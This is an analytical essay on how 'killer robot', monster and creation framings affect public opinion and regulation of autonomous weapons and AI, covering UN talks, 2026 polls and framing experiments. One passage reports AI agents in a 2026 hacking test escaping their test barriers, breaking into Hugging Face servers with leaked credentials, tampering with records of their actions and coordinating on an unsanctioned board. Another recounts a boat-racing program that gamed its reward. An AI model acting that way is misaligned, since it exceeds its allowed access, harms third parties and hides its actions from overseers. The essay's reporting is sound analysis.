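A slogan might have no effect because films have already made people hostile to autonomous weapons. Kevin Young and Carpenter examined this possibility in an experiment published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority, a political science site. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. If thinking about science fiction makes people more hostile to the weapons, the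 first half should have been more opposed.

Answering questions about science fiction films first did not make respondents overall more opposed to autonomous weapons, and calling the weapons "killer robots" again made no difference. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and more opposed still if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter found this effect of question order only among the most devoted viewers. Few respondents overall mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

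Like the readers of *Prey*, the fans chose their own fiction, so the link between heavy viewing and opposition does not show that the films caused the opposition. The order of the questions is better evidence, since the researchers assigned it at random. However, the order mattered only in a small group, and effects that appear in one subgroup but not overall are often due to chance. If the keenest fans were a tenth of the sample, for example, the comparison would rest on about 50 people on each side.

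Being asked about a film also has a much weaker effect than watching one. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on the effects of dystopian fiction. In one, some people read passages and watched clips from a dystopian series, while a control group answered the questions without seeing any. Across the experiments, dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it.

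The second finding is some evidence against the worry that frightening stories make people fatalistic. The first is less encouraging for supporters of regulation. In popular dystopias such as *The Hunger Games*, heroes rebel against a tyrannical government, which gives audiences little reason to favor new powers for officials. Jones and Paris did not study stories about machines, so their results may not apply to *The Terminator*. But they do show that fiction can change political attitudes without increasing support for the rules a campaigner wants.

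### When the enemy has them too

Public opinion has unusual legal importance in this dispute. Under the Martens clause, which diplomats added to the laws of war in 1899, people remain protected by "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch argued that governments should consider that many people find autonomous weapons shocking. This argument is stronger if most of the public opposes the weapons.

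Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, accepted that Americans opposed autonomous weapons in principle but questioned how firm their opposition was. In his two survey experiments, which presented different military situations, Americans were more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him telling an audience that moral qualms disappear once adversaries are building and deploying the technology.

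Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that every situation Horowitz described, apart from the baseline, favoured the weapons. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if she had asked people to imagine weapons that "turned on their masters" or slaughtered civilians. She thought people's answers to a plain question were the best guide to the public conscience. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he was studying how political arguments change opinion rather than measuring opinion "in a vacuum".

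Carpenter is right that an experiment with arguments from only one side can't show which side would win a real debate. The scenario she mentioned as an unfair example is the monster story itself, and testing it alongside the others would have shown whether fear of the machine could outweigh fear of the enemy. But Horowitz's point matters more for campaigners. Governments that want these weapons will certainly say that rivals are building them and that the weapons save soldiers' lives. A majority that shrinks when people hear these arguments is weaker than the 2013 figures suggest.

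In the answers Carpenter had sorted from her survey, supporters of the weapons most often said they wanted to protect American troops. Yet military personnel, veterans and their families were more strongly opposed than the general public, and people on active duty were the most opposed. The sample of 1,000 probably included very few people on active duty, so a larger survey is needed to test that last result.

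Nearly all of this research is about Americans, although the public conscience presumably includes people everywhere. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, point out that most studies cover a single Western public and that researchers know little about whether stories about AI affect people's opinions of it.

### Thirteen years of UN talks

The most plausible drawback of the name "killer robots" was that it invited ridicule. A reader who commented on Carpenter's 2013 post worried that "comic-book like language" would make it easier for opponents to belittle a serious issue. But Carpenter wrote that jokes about science fiction could make an ugly argument less hostile and help people who disagreed about the weapons feel like fellow nerds.

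The name "killer robots" did not stop diplomats from taking up the subject. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In November 2013, seven months after the campaign began, its member states agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they first met to do so in May 2014. The negotiators used the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", so the campaign could keep its slogan for the press.

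The talks have still not produced a treaty. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged them to work towards an agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

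On 21 November, after an all-night session, the convention's members gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary standards, Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons, and Israel also opposed binding measures. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few governments were able to block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

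The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but the governments that blocked a treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

The name "killer robots" has little to do with this deadlock, because the American and Russian objections concern military freedom and the adequacy of existing law. The slogan has not shaped the proposed rules either. The Red Cross wants "meaningful human control" over the use of force. This requirement concerns the people who operate a weapon and does not depend on the image of a killer robot.

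Some of the world's strongest armies want autonomous weapons, whereas hardly anyone wanted to clone a baby. The voting rules also favour those armies, while the rules in the European dispute over GM crops favoured the worried governments. Under rules like Geneva's, a campaign could win over most of the world's public and still not get a treaty.

Reuters reports that some observers and former officers now say states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention. Jody Williams's landmine campaign succeeded this way in 1997, after talks under the same convention had failed to produce a ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be negotiated the same way, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States and Russia have never joined the landmine treaty.

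## Monster and creation talk about AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, published another about AI in general. Its thousands of signatories, including Elon Musk, asked laboratories to stop developing the most advanced systems for six months, and questioned whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. The laboratories did not pause. Since then, safety advocates, company founders, journalists and the American president have described AI as a creature, a beast or a superior intelligence, though they often want opposite things.

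### Creatures, gods and a burning boat

Most people who warn about AI come from the companies building it, from universities or from both, according to AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). Some of them describe AI with images from myth and horror. In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth called for slowing the race towards "God-like AI". Researchers joked that a chatbot was a shoggoth (a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories) wearing a smiling mask.

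Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used monster framing at greater length in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He recalled being afraid of shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and seeing only clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "true creatures". He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said it was "of our own creation" and that people needed to work out how to tame it.

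His main example of what can go wrong is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game, which he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about in 2016. The program was supposed to win the race, but it got its reward from points, so it steered the boat in circles to hit the same target again and again. The boat crashed into walls, caught fire and never finished. The example has no creature in it, and the harm came from a badly chosen goal, so it is much closer to Wiener's literal-minded magic than to *Frankenstein*.

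Clark also said his policy ideas did not depend on whether AI is self-aware. He wanted the public to force companies like his to share economic data, monitor their products for harm to mental health and children, and publish what they know about AI systems with the wrong goals. A legislator could support all of this while thinking of AI as ordinary software.

Amodei prefers a different image in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which starts from a scene in the film *Contact* where an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. In this image, humanity is the immature party, and growing up is a better remedy than confining AI.

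### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, responded angrily to a post by Clark. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies shaping rules to serve themselves, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

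Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei rejected the charge and that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman defended the company.

A company can sincerely believe that its product is dangerous and still profit from rules that its rivals can't afford. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, says small companies cannot absorb the costs of safety rules. The best evidence about regulatory capture is therefore the content of a proposed rule, not the tone of the person proposing it. Requiring only the largest developers to publish safety tests would cost startups almost nothing, while requiring every developer to obtain a licence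 would cost them a great deal. Clark asked for disclosure, which is among the cheaper kinds of regulation but could still burden small companies if legislators didn't exempt them.

The "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, call their opponents a well-financed doomsday "cult", but they have money at stake too. AFP describes them as fundamentally opposed to regulation and as making their fortunes from the technology's success. The investor Marc Andreessen and his allies fund political groups that support pro-AI candidates in both parties, and Anthropic leads an effort to match their spending.

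Clark's language probably made the accusation easier, since a dry request for disclosure would have been harder to call fear-mongering. In the same speech, he said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a description of the alleged strategy. But Anthropic's support for state laws would have annoyed Sacks anyway, so the creature metaphor may have helped him word his criticism without being the reason for it.

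### Danger as advertising

Critics also suspect that talk of danger helps to sell AI, because a machine that might take over the world would have to be very capable, and capability appeals to investors and customers. Clark's speech shows why they suspect this, since parts of it would work equally well as a sales pitch. He praised Anthropic's newest model for its coding, then said that it showed more signs of knowing it was a tool, and that he was sure the pile of clothes was "coming to life".

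The hype objection justifies asking for evidence, but not dismissing the warnings. A warning can serve as advertising and still be true, just as arms manufacturers can truthfully advertise how destructive their weapons are. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that by September 2026, leaders of the top AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. That would be an odd way to advertise their products, although a slowdown could also protect whichever companies are already ahead.

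President Trump uses the language of superior minds without warning of danger. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that at the United Nations in September 2026, he proposed renaming AI "super intelligence" and told world leaders that whoever wins it "wins". Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the word famous as a name for a dangerous machine that people might be unable to control. Trump presented it as the prize in a race, a framing that naturally encourages faster development. He has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

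On 29 September, an executive order told federal agencies to use the new name for all AI, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. On the same day, Trump and AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so the administration could evidently use the same grand name for both a race and precautions.

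### Beasts in the press

Journalists drew different conclusions from the same imagery in late 2026. On 15 September, AFP published *'We unleashed the beast'* (2026), an article about the world's hopes and fears for AI and the debate on how to regulate it.

A day later, Webster (2026) pointed out in *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma* that most readers remember the monster, but the book is about the scientist, who is horrified by what he has made and abandons it. This abandonment reading usually supports duties for makers. Webster instead used it to question the makers' motives, asking why AI laboratories wanted Washington to write rules for them and why their plan favoured the frontrunners.

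*Creator and destroyer* (2026), a Buenos Aires Times opinion article from 29 August, was more fatalistic, saying that people in AI who ask for a pause to give governments time "must know that nothing like this is going to happen". Patricca's November article, by contrast, used *Frankenstein* to argue for reining AI in. Between them, these writers used monsters and creators to support regulation, to cast suspicion on it and to doubt that it would come. This is what Nisbet meant when he warned against confusing a frame with a policy position.

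### What each comparison suggests to a legislator

Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023) is the most useful catalogue of this language. This literature review lists 55 analogies for AI and what each emphasises to policymakers. The most relevant ones follow.

| AI as... | What the analogy emphasises |
|---|---|
| An alien, including the shoggoth | Inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception |
| A god or demon | A force beyond human understanding or control |
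| An animal | Limited autonomy, liability for harm, and protection from abuse |
| Our creation, or "mind children" | Parental duties, and the example that humanity sets |
| An optimisation process | Systems that pursue the wrong target |
| A tool | Reliability and engineering |
| A product | Purchasing rules and product safety |
| A trick | Exaggerated claims, and hype that distracts from social problems |
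| A source of catastrophic risk | Whether to pause or halt development |

The god and demon metaphors are the least helpful to someone drafting a law, because nobody can inspect or license a force beyond human control. The animal metaphor is more promising because English and American courts have long made the keeper of a wild animal pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. A campaigner who calls AI a beast could therefore ask for the same strict liability, and the metaphor would put the blame on the owner.

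Creation framing can make people concerned for the AI itself, which safety campaigners may not expect. The parental duties in Maas's list are duties towards the AI. Langdon Winner wanted inventors to look after their inventions for the public's sake, but someone who thinks of AI as a child may care more about how people treat the AI.

Maas describes what each analogy emphasises in principle, but did not test whether hearing it changes a policymaker's mind. The clearest examples of analogies affecting law involve more ordinary comparisons. A 1996 American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If judges decide that a chatbot is like a search engine, its developer may get some of that protection. If they decide that it creates content, the developer could be liable for its false statements. Because courts have to fit new technology into old categories, the search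 engine comparison could matter more to AI companies than monster metaphors.

### The objection to "rogue" minds

Sinha thinks nearly all of this vocabulary does harm because words that compare software to minds distort people's understanding and misdirect both their worries and the law. The problem began with the name "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy chose in 1955 largely to distinguish his project from Wiener's cybernetics. People have measured computers against human minds ever since. "Hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statement, similarly suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth but has briefly stopped doing so.

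Some evidence supports the worry about policymakers. Maas cites a finding that AI researchers mostly define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance. Defining AI this way could make policymakers think more about future threats than present systems.

Sinha's most important example is a break-in in July 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents got past the barriers around the test, used leaked passwords and other credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tampered with records of what they had done. Sinha objects to the metaphors of "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency" in reports of the incident.

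The incident is almost as alarming when described in plain language. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. A reader who never saw the word "rogue" would still have good reason to want stricter controls on such tests. METR's explanation also resembles Clark's burning boat more than a rebellion, so the monster metaphor misrepresented the cause of the danger, though it did not exaggerate how serious the danger was.

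Sinha's argument about blame is stronger. "Rogue agents" sounds like an excuse for the company that built the agents and ran the test. Even so, the phrase did not stop California from suing OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Earlier cases also suggest that lawmakers can ignore such imagery, since the rules that followed the talk of a monster in Cambridge and grey goo in Britain reflected neither image.

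### What ordinary people compare AI to

Ordinary Americans rarely describe AI as a monster when researchers ask them for a metaphor. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 people a month over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like". They used software to group 11,790 usable answers by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

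Tools, such as calculators and Swiss Army knives, made up 10 percent of the answers, and brains made up another 10 percent. Search engines made up 9 percent, and assistants and robots 8 percent each. Genies, grouped with wizards and fortune-tellers, made up 4 percent, animals 2 percent, gods 1 percent, and characters from folklore, including the devil, 1 percent. There was no group for monsters, though one person compared AI to a tame wolf and some of the robot answers referred to Terminators.

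The wording of the question may have discouraged monster metaphors. Participants had to give the best metaphor for how AI works, and someone who fears that AI will kill everyone might still say that it works like a search engine. The survey also ended almost two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. The answers are good evidence of how people pictured AI in daily use, but weaker evidence of what they feared.

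Cheng and colleagues also measured people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. Those who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. This partly supports the hype objection, because seeing AI as godlike seems to go with confidence rather than fear. People who said "genie" mostly meant that AI could do amazing things, and seldom that it would grant a wish too literally.

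These links were weak. Age, sex, race and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the differences in trust. Adding the 20 types of metaphor explained another 3 percent, and adding how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI seem explained 6 percent more. The results also do not show that metaphors create trust, since people who already trust AI may choose flattering comparisons. The researchers did not ask about support for regulation, which is separate from trust.

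During the study, ordinary people compared AI more often to friends, teachers, assistants and gods, and less often to computers and search engines. Their metaphors did not show a growing fear of AI as a monster.

### Support for rules before and after the summer of 2026

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before the alarming events of 2026. In December 2025, 60 percent did, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By early October 2026, 66 percent wanted more regulation and only 12 percent wanted less. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57 percent wanted more regulation.

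Two other national polls that September covered the pace of AI development and AI safety. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on interviews with 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between a news agency and a research institute. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a question about human survival.

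| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | How fast is AI developing in the US? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
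| Navigator, early October | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More 66%, less 12% |

The wording explains some of the 20-point gap between support for safety standards and support for more regulation. Few people oppose safety standards in principle, but to want "more" regulation, a person needs some idea of how much there is already, and "regulation" can suggest paperwork as well as safety. The question about survival is also easy to agree with, because someone can be "somewhat concerned" that a thing "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

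Quinnipiac also gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said companies should slow down. Together, more than three-quarters wanted a pause or a slowdown, which Trump had resisted and the Buenos Aires Times thought would never happen.

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. A campaign built only around a creature that turns on its makers would therefore address the greater concern of about a third of the public. It would also need a messenger people trust, since 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Navigator Research's survey, independent experts were the most popular choice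 to regulate AI, and 48 percent put them among the three groups they trusted most to do it.

Democrats and Republicans differ more over how dangerous AI is than over whether to regulate it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an *Economist* survey from 18 to 21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Navigator found that 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many Republicans want more regulation without considering the risks very serious. A campaign that tries to frighten them first may be making its job needlessly hard.

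The share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled in ten months, while support for more regulation rose by a tenth. The share was 7 percent in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. AI still ranked far below the cost of living, which 61 percent chose, but was level with crime and taxes.

### What else happened in 2026

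The beast headlines appeared alongside much other AI news, while salience was rising quickly. The July break-in showed that AI agents could attack a real company. Sinha reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". In the same month, company leaders called for a slowdown and the president publicly disagreed.

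Many people had more everyday worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, had become an issue in major election campaigns. Clark had mentioned child safety as a public worry a year earlier. In October 2026, 35 percent of Navigator's respondents ranked a group of social harms, including students failing to learn needed skills, among their top two concerns.

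These causes are hard to separate from one another, and the effect of the metaphor is even harder to separate from the effect of the news. Editors compare AI to beasts and Frankenstein's monster when something alarming has happened, so the use of monster words and public concern would rise together even if the words had no effect on anyone. Most readers also saw the metaphor in an article that gave them real reasons to worry, and the pollsters did not ask which articles they had read.

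The 60 percent who wanted more regulation in December 2025 were polled before the break-in and the headlines of the following autumn, so they could not have been reacting to either, though they may have heard earlier warnings and grown up with *The Terminator*. Quinnipiac found in September that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, although the break-in, Coxon's resignation and the beast headlines all came between the two polls.

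The six-point rise in support for regulation is also small enough to have many possible explanations. Across many experiments, metaphorical wording moved policy views by an average of only a point or two compared with plain language, though in some studies calling crime a beast instead of a virus moved them much more. Monster words could therefore explain part of the rise or none of it. Those experiments did not measure salience, which rose the most.

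## Experiments that exposed people to frightening accounts of AI

Experiments can separate the effect of monster metaphors from the effect of the alarming news around them, which polls can't do. Several teams have shown people frightening accounts of AI since 2020, but nearly all used plain descriptions of what could go wrong, and only one showed people recognisable monsters.

### Pictures of the Terminator and Ultron

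In a 2020 experiment, Bingaman and colleagues varied both the text people read about AI and the pictures they saw. The text was hopeful, frightening, both or neither. Some people saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Others saw two real household robots, no pictures, or film villains: a Terminator, the logo of Skynet (the computer system behind it) and Ultron, the hostile AI of a superhero film. Combining the four kinds of text with the four picture conditions made 16 groups of about 120 people each.

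The researchers call their frightening sentence, which warned of the end of humanity, a Pandora's box frame, but it describes a risk and mentions no creature. The monster framing appeared only in the film pictures, which by themselves had no detectable effect on support for AI.

The sentences had little more effect. Neither group differed reliably from the control group, and the effect size between the two groups was 0.17. If responses follow a bell curve, then in a random pair with one reader from each group, the reader of the hopeful sentence would be more favourable about 55 times in 100.

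The effects may be this small partly because people already know frightening stories about AI. In a separate national survey by Brewer and others, respondents themselves described AI in terms of both social progress and Pandora's box. A control group whose members have seen *The Terminator* has already been exposed to monster framing, so the experiment measures only the effect of additional exposure.

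The pictures mattered in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22 out of 4, among people who read the frightening sentence beside the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful sentence beside the speaker and the Siri logo. That gap of 0.48 points has an effect size of nearly 0.6, but it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups. With groups this small, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and the lowest. Because the actual gap was larger and the extremes fell where one would expect, chance probably doesn't explain all of it. Pictures of monsters may strengthen a written warning but have little effect on their own.

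The exact figures may be unreliable because the published article gives an overall average of 2.65, which is higher than the average for any of the four texts. That is impossible if all the numbers describe the same data.

### A frightening article and support for federal regulation

In May 2024 researchers tested longer texts on about 3,000 Americans. A control group read a one-sentence definition of AI. A second group also read a 426-word mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All". A third read a 405-word article that covered the same subjects but described bad outcomes instead of good ones. In it, students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. The article also covered errors, surveillance and harm done by unfeeling robots, which were the closest thing in it to a monster.

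Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each article shifted the average answer compared with the control group.

| Question | Hopeful article | Frightening article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is it for the federal government to regulate AI's development? | No reliable change | +0.21 |
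| Does science overcome problems, rather than create new ones? | No reliable change | −0.22 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No reliable change | +0.31 |

The second row is the least certain. The researchers report the same two numbers, 0.24 and −0.67, for another question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. A copying error seems more likely than two different questions producing results that match to two decimal places in both groups. Support for development probably fell, since beliefs about AI's effects fell even further, but perhaps not by 0.67.

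The frightening article changed opinions of AI much more than it changed support for regulation. The reported significance levels imply an effect size of about 0.12 for regulation. If the figure of 0.67 is right, the effect size for development was nearly 0.4. With effects of these sizes, a randomly chosen reader of the article would be less keen on developing AI than a randomly chosen participant who hadn't read it about 61% of the time, and more keen on regulation only about 53% of the time.

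The difference is understandable, because becoming gloomier about AI doesn't give someone more confidence in federal agencies, and someone who now wants AI stopped may see little point in regulating it. The hopeful article improved people's view of AI without reliably reducing the importance they gave to regulation, which suggests that cheerful publicity is a poor way to weaken demand for rules.

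The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with an article, but the control group had no article to skip. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 in the hopeful group and 877 in the frightening one. If the groups began at the same size, each article group lost at least a third of its members. People who spend longer reading may care more about regulation to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect of the frightening article and hide any fall in support caused by the hopeful one. Comparing the two article groups with each other would largely avoid the problem, but the main published results compare each with the control group.

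The drop in faith in science could be a problem for safety campaigners, because Americans would rather have independent experts regulate AI than anyone else. But the question was about whether science solves problems or creates them, and a person could become more doubtful that science solves problems while still trusting a scientist to inspect a laboratory.

### Electricity, jobs and extinction

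Other experiments also found that a frightening message changed beliefs about AI more than it changed support for rules. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some Americans a short text about AI's electricity use, including the claim that putting AI into every Google search would use as much power in a year as Ireland. Other participants read that AI could save energy in buildings, and a control group read nothing. The researchers analysed responses from 2,142 people.

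On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about electricity lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29 points. It raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points, from an average of about 42. This second effect was small (an effect size of roughly 0.1) and was statistically significant only in a one-sided test (for an increase only). The message had about the same effect whether it came from a journalist or a scientist.

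People accepted the bad news but mostly kept their opinion of the rule, even though it targeted the harm they had just read about. Campaigners should find it easiest to persuade people in that case.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement in which a fictional politician said that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. Among those who read none, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

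Wanting politicians to act is different from supporting a particular rule, and Battiston and colleagues also measured the latter by asking people to choose among nine policies. The pessimistic and optimistic politicians' statements had clearly different effects on support for a tax on robots. But all three statements slightly raised support for tighter regulation or the break-up of big technology companies, by similar amounts, perhaps because any statement reminded people that AI was a matter for politics.

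A threat to someone's own job may have more effect on support for specific policies. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a video of AI performing the task they did most often at work. This affected their support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Extinction is closer to the subject of the monster stories. In 2023, Johanna Roniger, a master's student at Oxford, tested how 1,200 Americans responded to warnings about it. She divided them into a control group and three groups that each read an article on how people might misuse powerful AI or lose control of it. One covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

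The fearful article did the most to convince people that AI could cause extinction. Nine percent of its readers rated this risk as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. But all three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences among the three articles could easily be due to chance. The fearful article had a clearer advantage in raising support for one policy, a six-month pause in some AI development.

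Roniger's fearful readers supported a regulator more than the control group did, so they do not seem to have fallen into the fatalism that Nisbet worried about. Still, people who thought regulation would work were more likely to want it, and readers found the fearful article less believable than the hopeful one. Those two findings are weaker because she assigned the articles at random but not people's reactions to them. She also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

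### Where the monsters were

The frightening messages differ in what they described and in whether anyone asked about rules afterwards.

| What people saw | Monster or creation metaphor? | Support for rules, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about the end of humanity | No, a risk | Not measured |
| Pictures of the Terminator and Ultron | Monster | Not measured |
| An article on jobs, schools, errors and surveillance | No, risks | Higher, by an effect size of about 0.12 |
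| A text on electricity use | No, a risk | Higher, by about 0.1 |
| A politician's statement on lost jobs | No, a risk | Higher for "intervention", by about 0.14 |
| A fearful article on extinction | No, a risk | Higher for a federal regulator |

None of these experiments both tested a monster metaphor and measured support for regulation, and none tested creation framing. The increases in the last column show that frightening information can slightly raise support for regulation, but not that calling AI a beast would do the same. The average effect Brugman and colleagues found for metaphorical wording was only about a third as large as the effects in the table.

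Many other framing experiments measure only feelings about AI. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two such experiments with a total of 1,730 Germans. In one, an article about progress produced more trust in AI than one about risk. In the other, people talked to a chatbot, and the framing had an indirect effect by changing how afraid they were. Trust and fear both matter, but the experiments above show that changing either may have little effect on support for regulation.

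A rougher comparison suggests that warnings about creatures may be less persuasive than warnings about human mistakes. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes polls in which each person saw one of 11 arguments about AI risk and estimated the chance of human extinction or disempowerment before and after. The arguments that raised estimates most were about normal human activity getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or things moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new beings, including one that called AI a second species, raised estimates less.

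The argument resembling Wiener's literal-minded magic ranked above the one resembling a monster. But only about 45 people saw each of the 11 arguments, and people found a dummy argument about AI and music production more compelling than most of the real ones. The ranking justifies running a proper experiment but is too weak a basis for rewriting a campaign.

### How much room was left

Small effects on support for regulation could be ceiling effects. If so many people already rate their support near the top of the scale, even a very persuasive message can hardly raise the average.

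Support for AI safety regulation is already so high that campaigners have little room to raise it. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so a message that won over one in five of everyone else would raise support by less than 3 points. Mandatory safety standards also beat every alternative when people had to choose in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters.

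A ceiling effect can also make a message seem to work on only one political side. In the conference paper *Who, why, and when to regulate AI*, Abendroth-Dias reports an experiment in which 1,310 people in Europe and America read about disinformation, job losses or dangers to children online. Reading about disinformation and child safety influenced conservatives' views on regulating AI more than liberals' views. Liberals already supported regulation more, so they may have had less room to increase their support. Alternatively, conservatives may care more about these two risks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing conservatives and liberals who began with the same level of support.

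The ceiling on support for regulation does not fully explain these results. If it were the main obstacle, good news about AI should have lowered support much more easily than bad news raised it, because support had more room to fall than to rise. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the hopeful text lowered support by 4.2 points, and the frightening text raised it by 5.4. The hopeful article of 2024 did not reliably lower support. Opinions on regulation seem fairly steady whether the news is good or bad, perhaps because they rest on people's views of government and business as well as AI.

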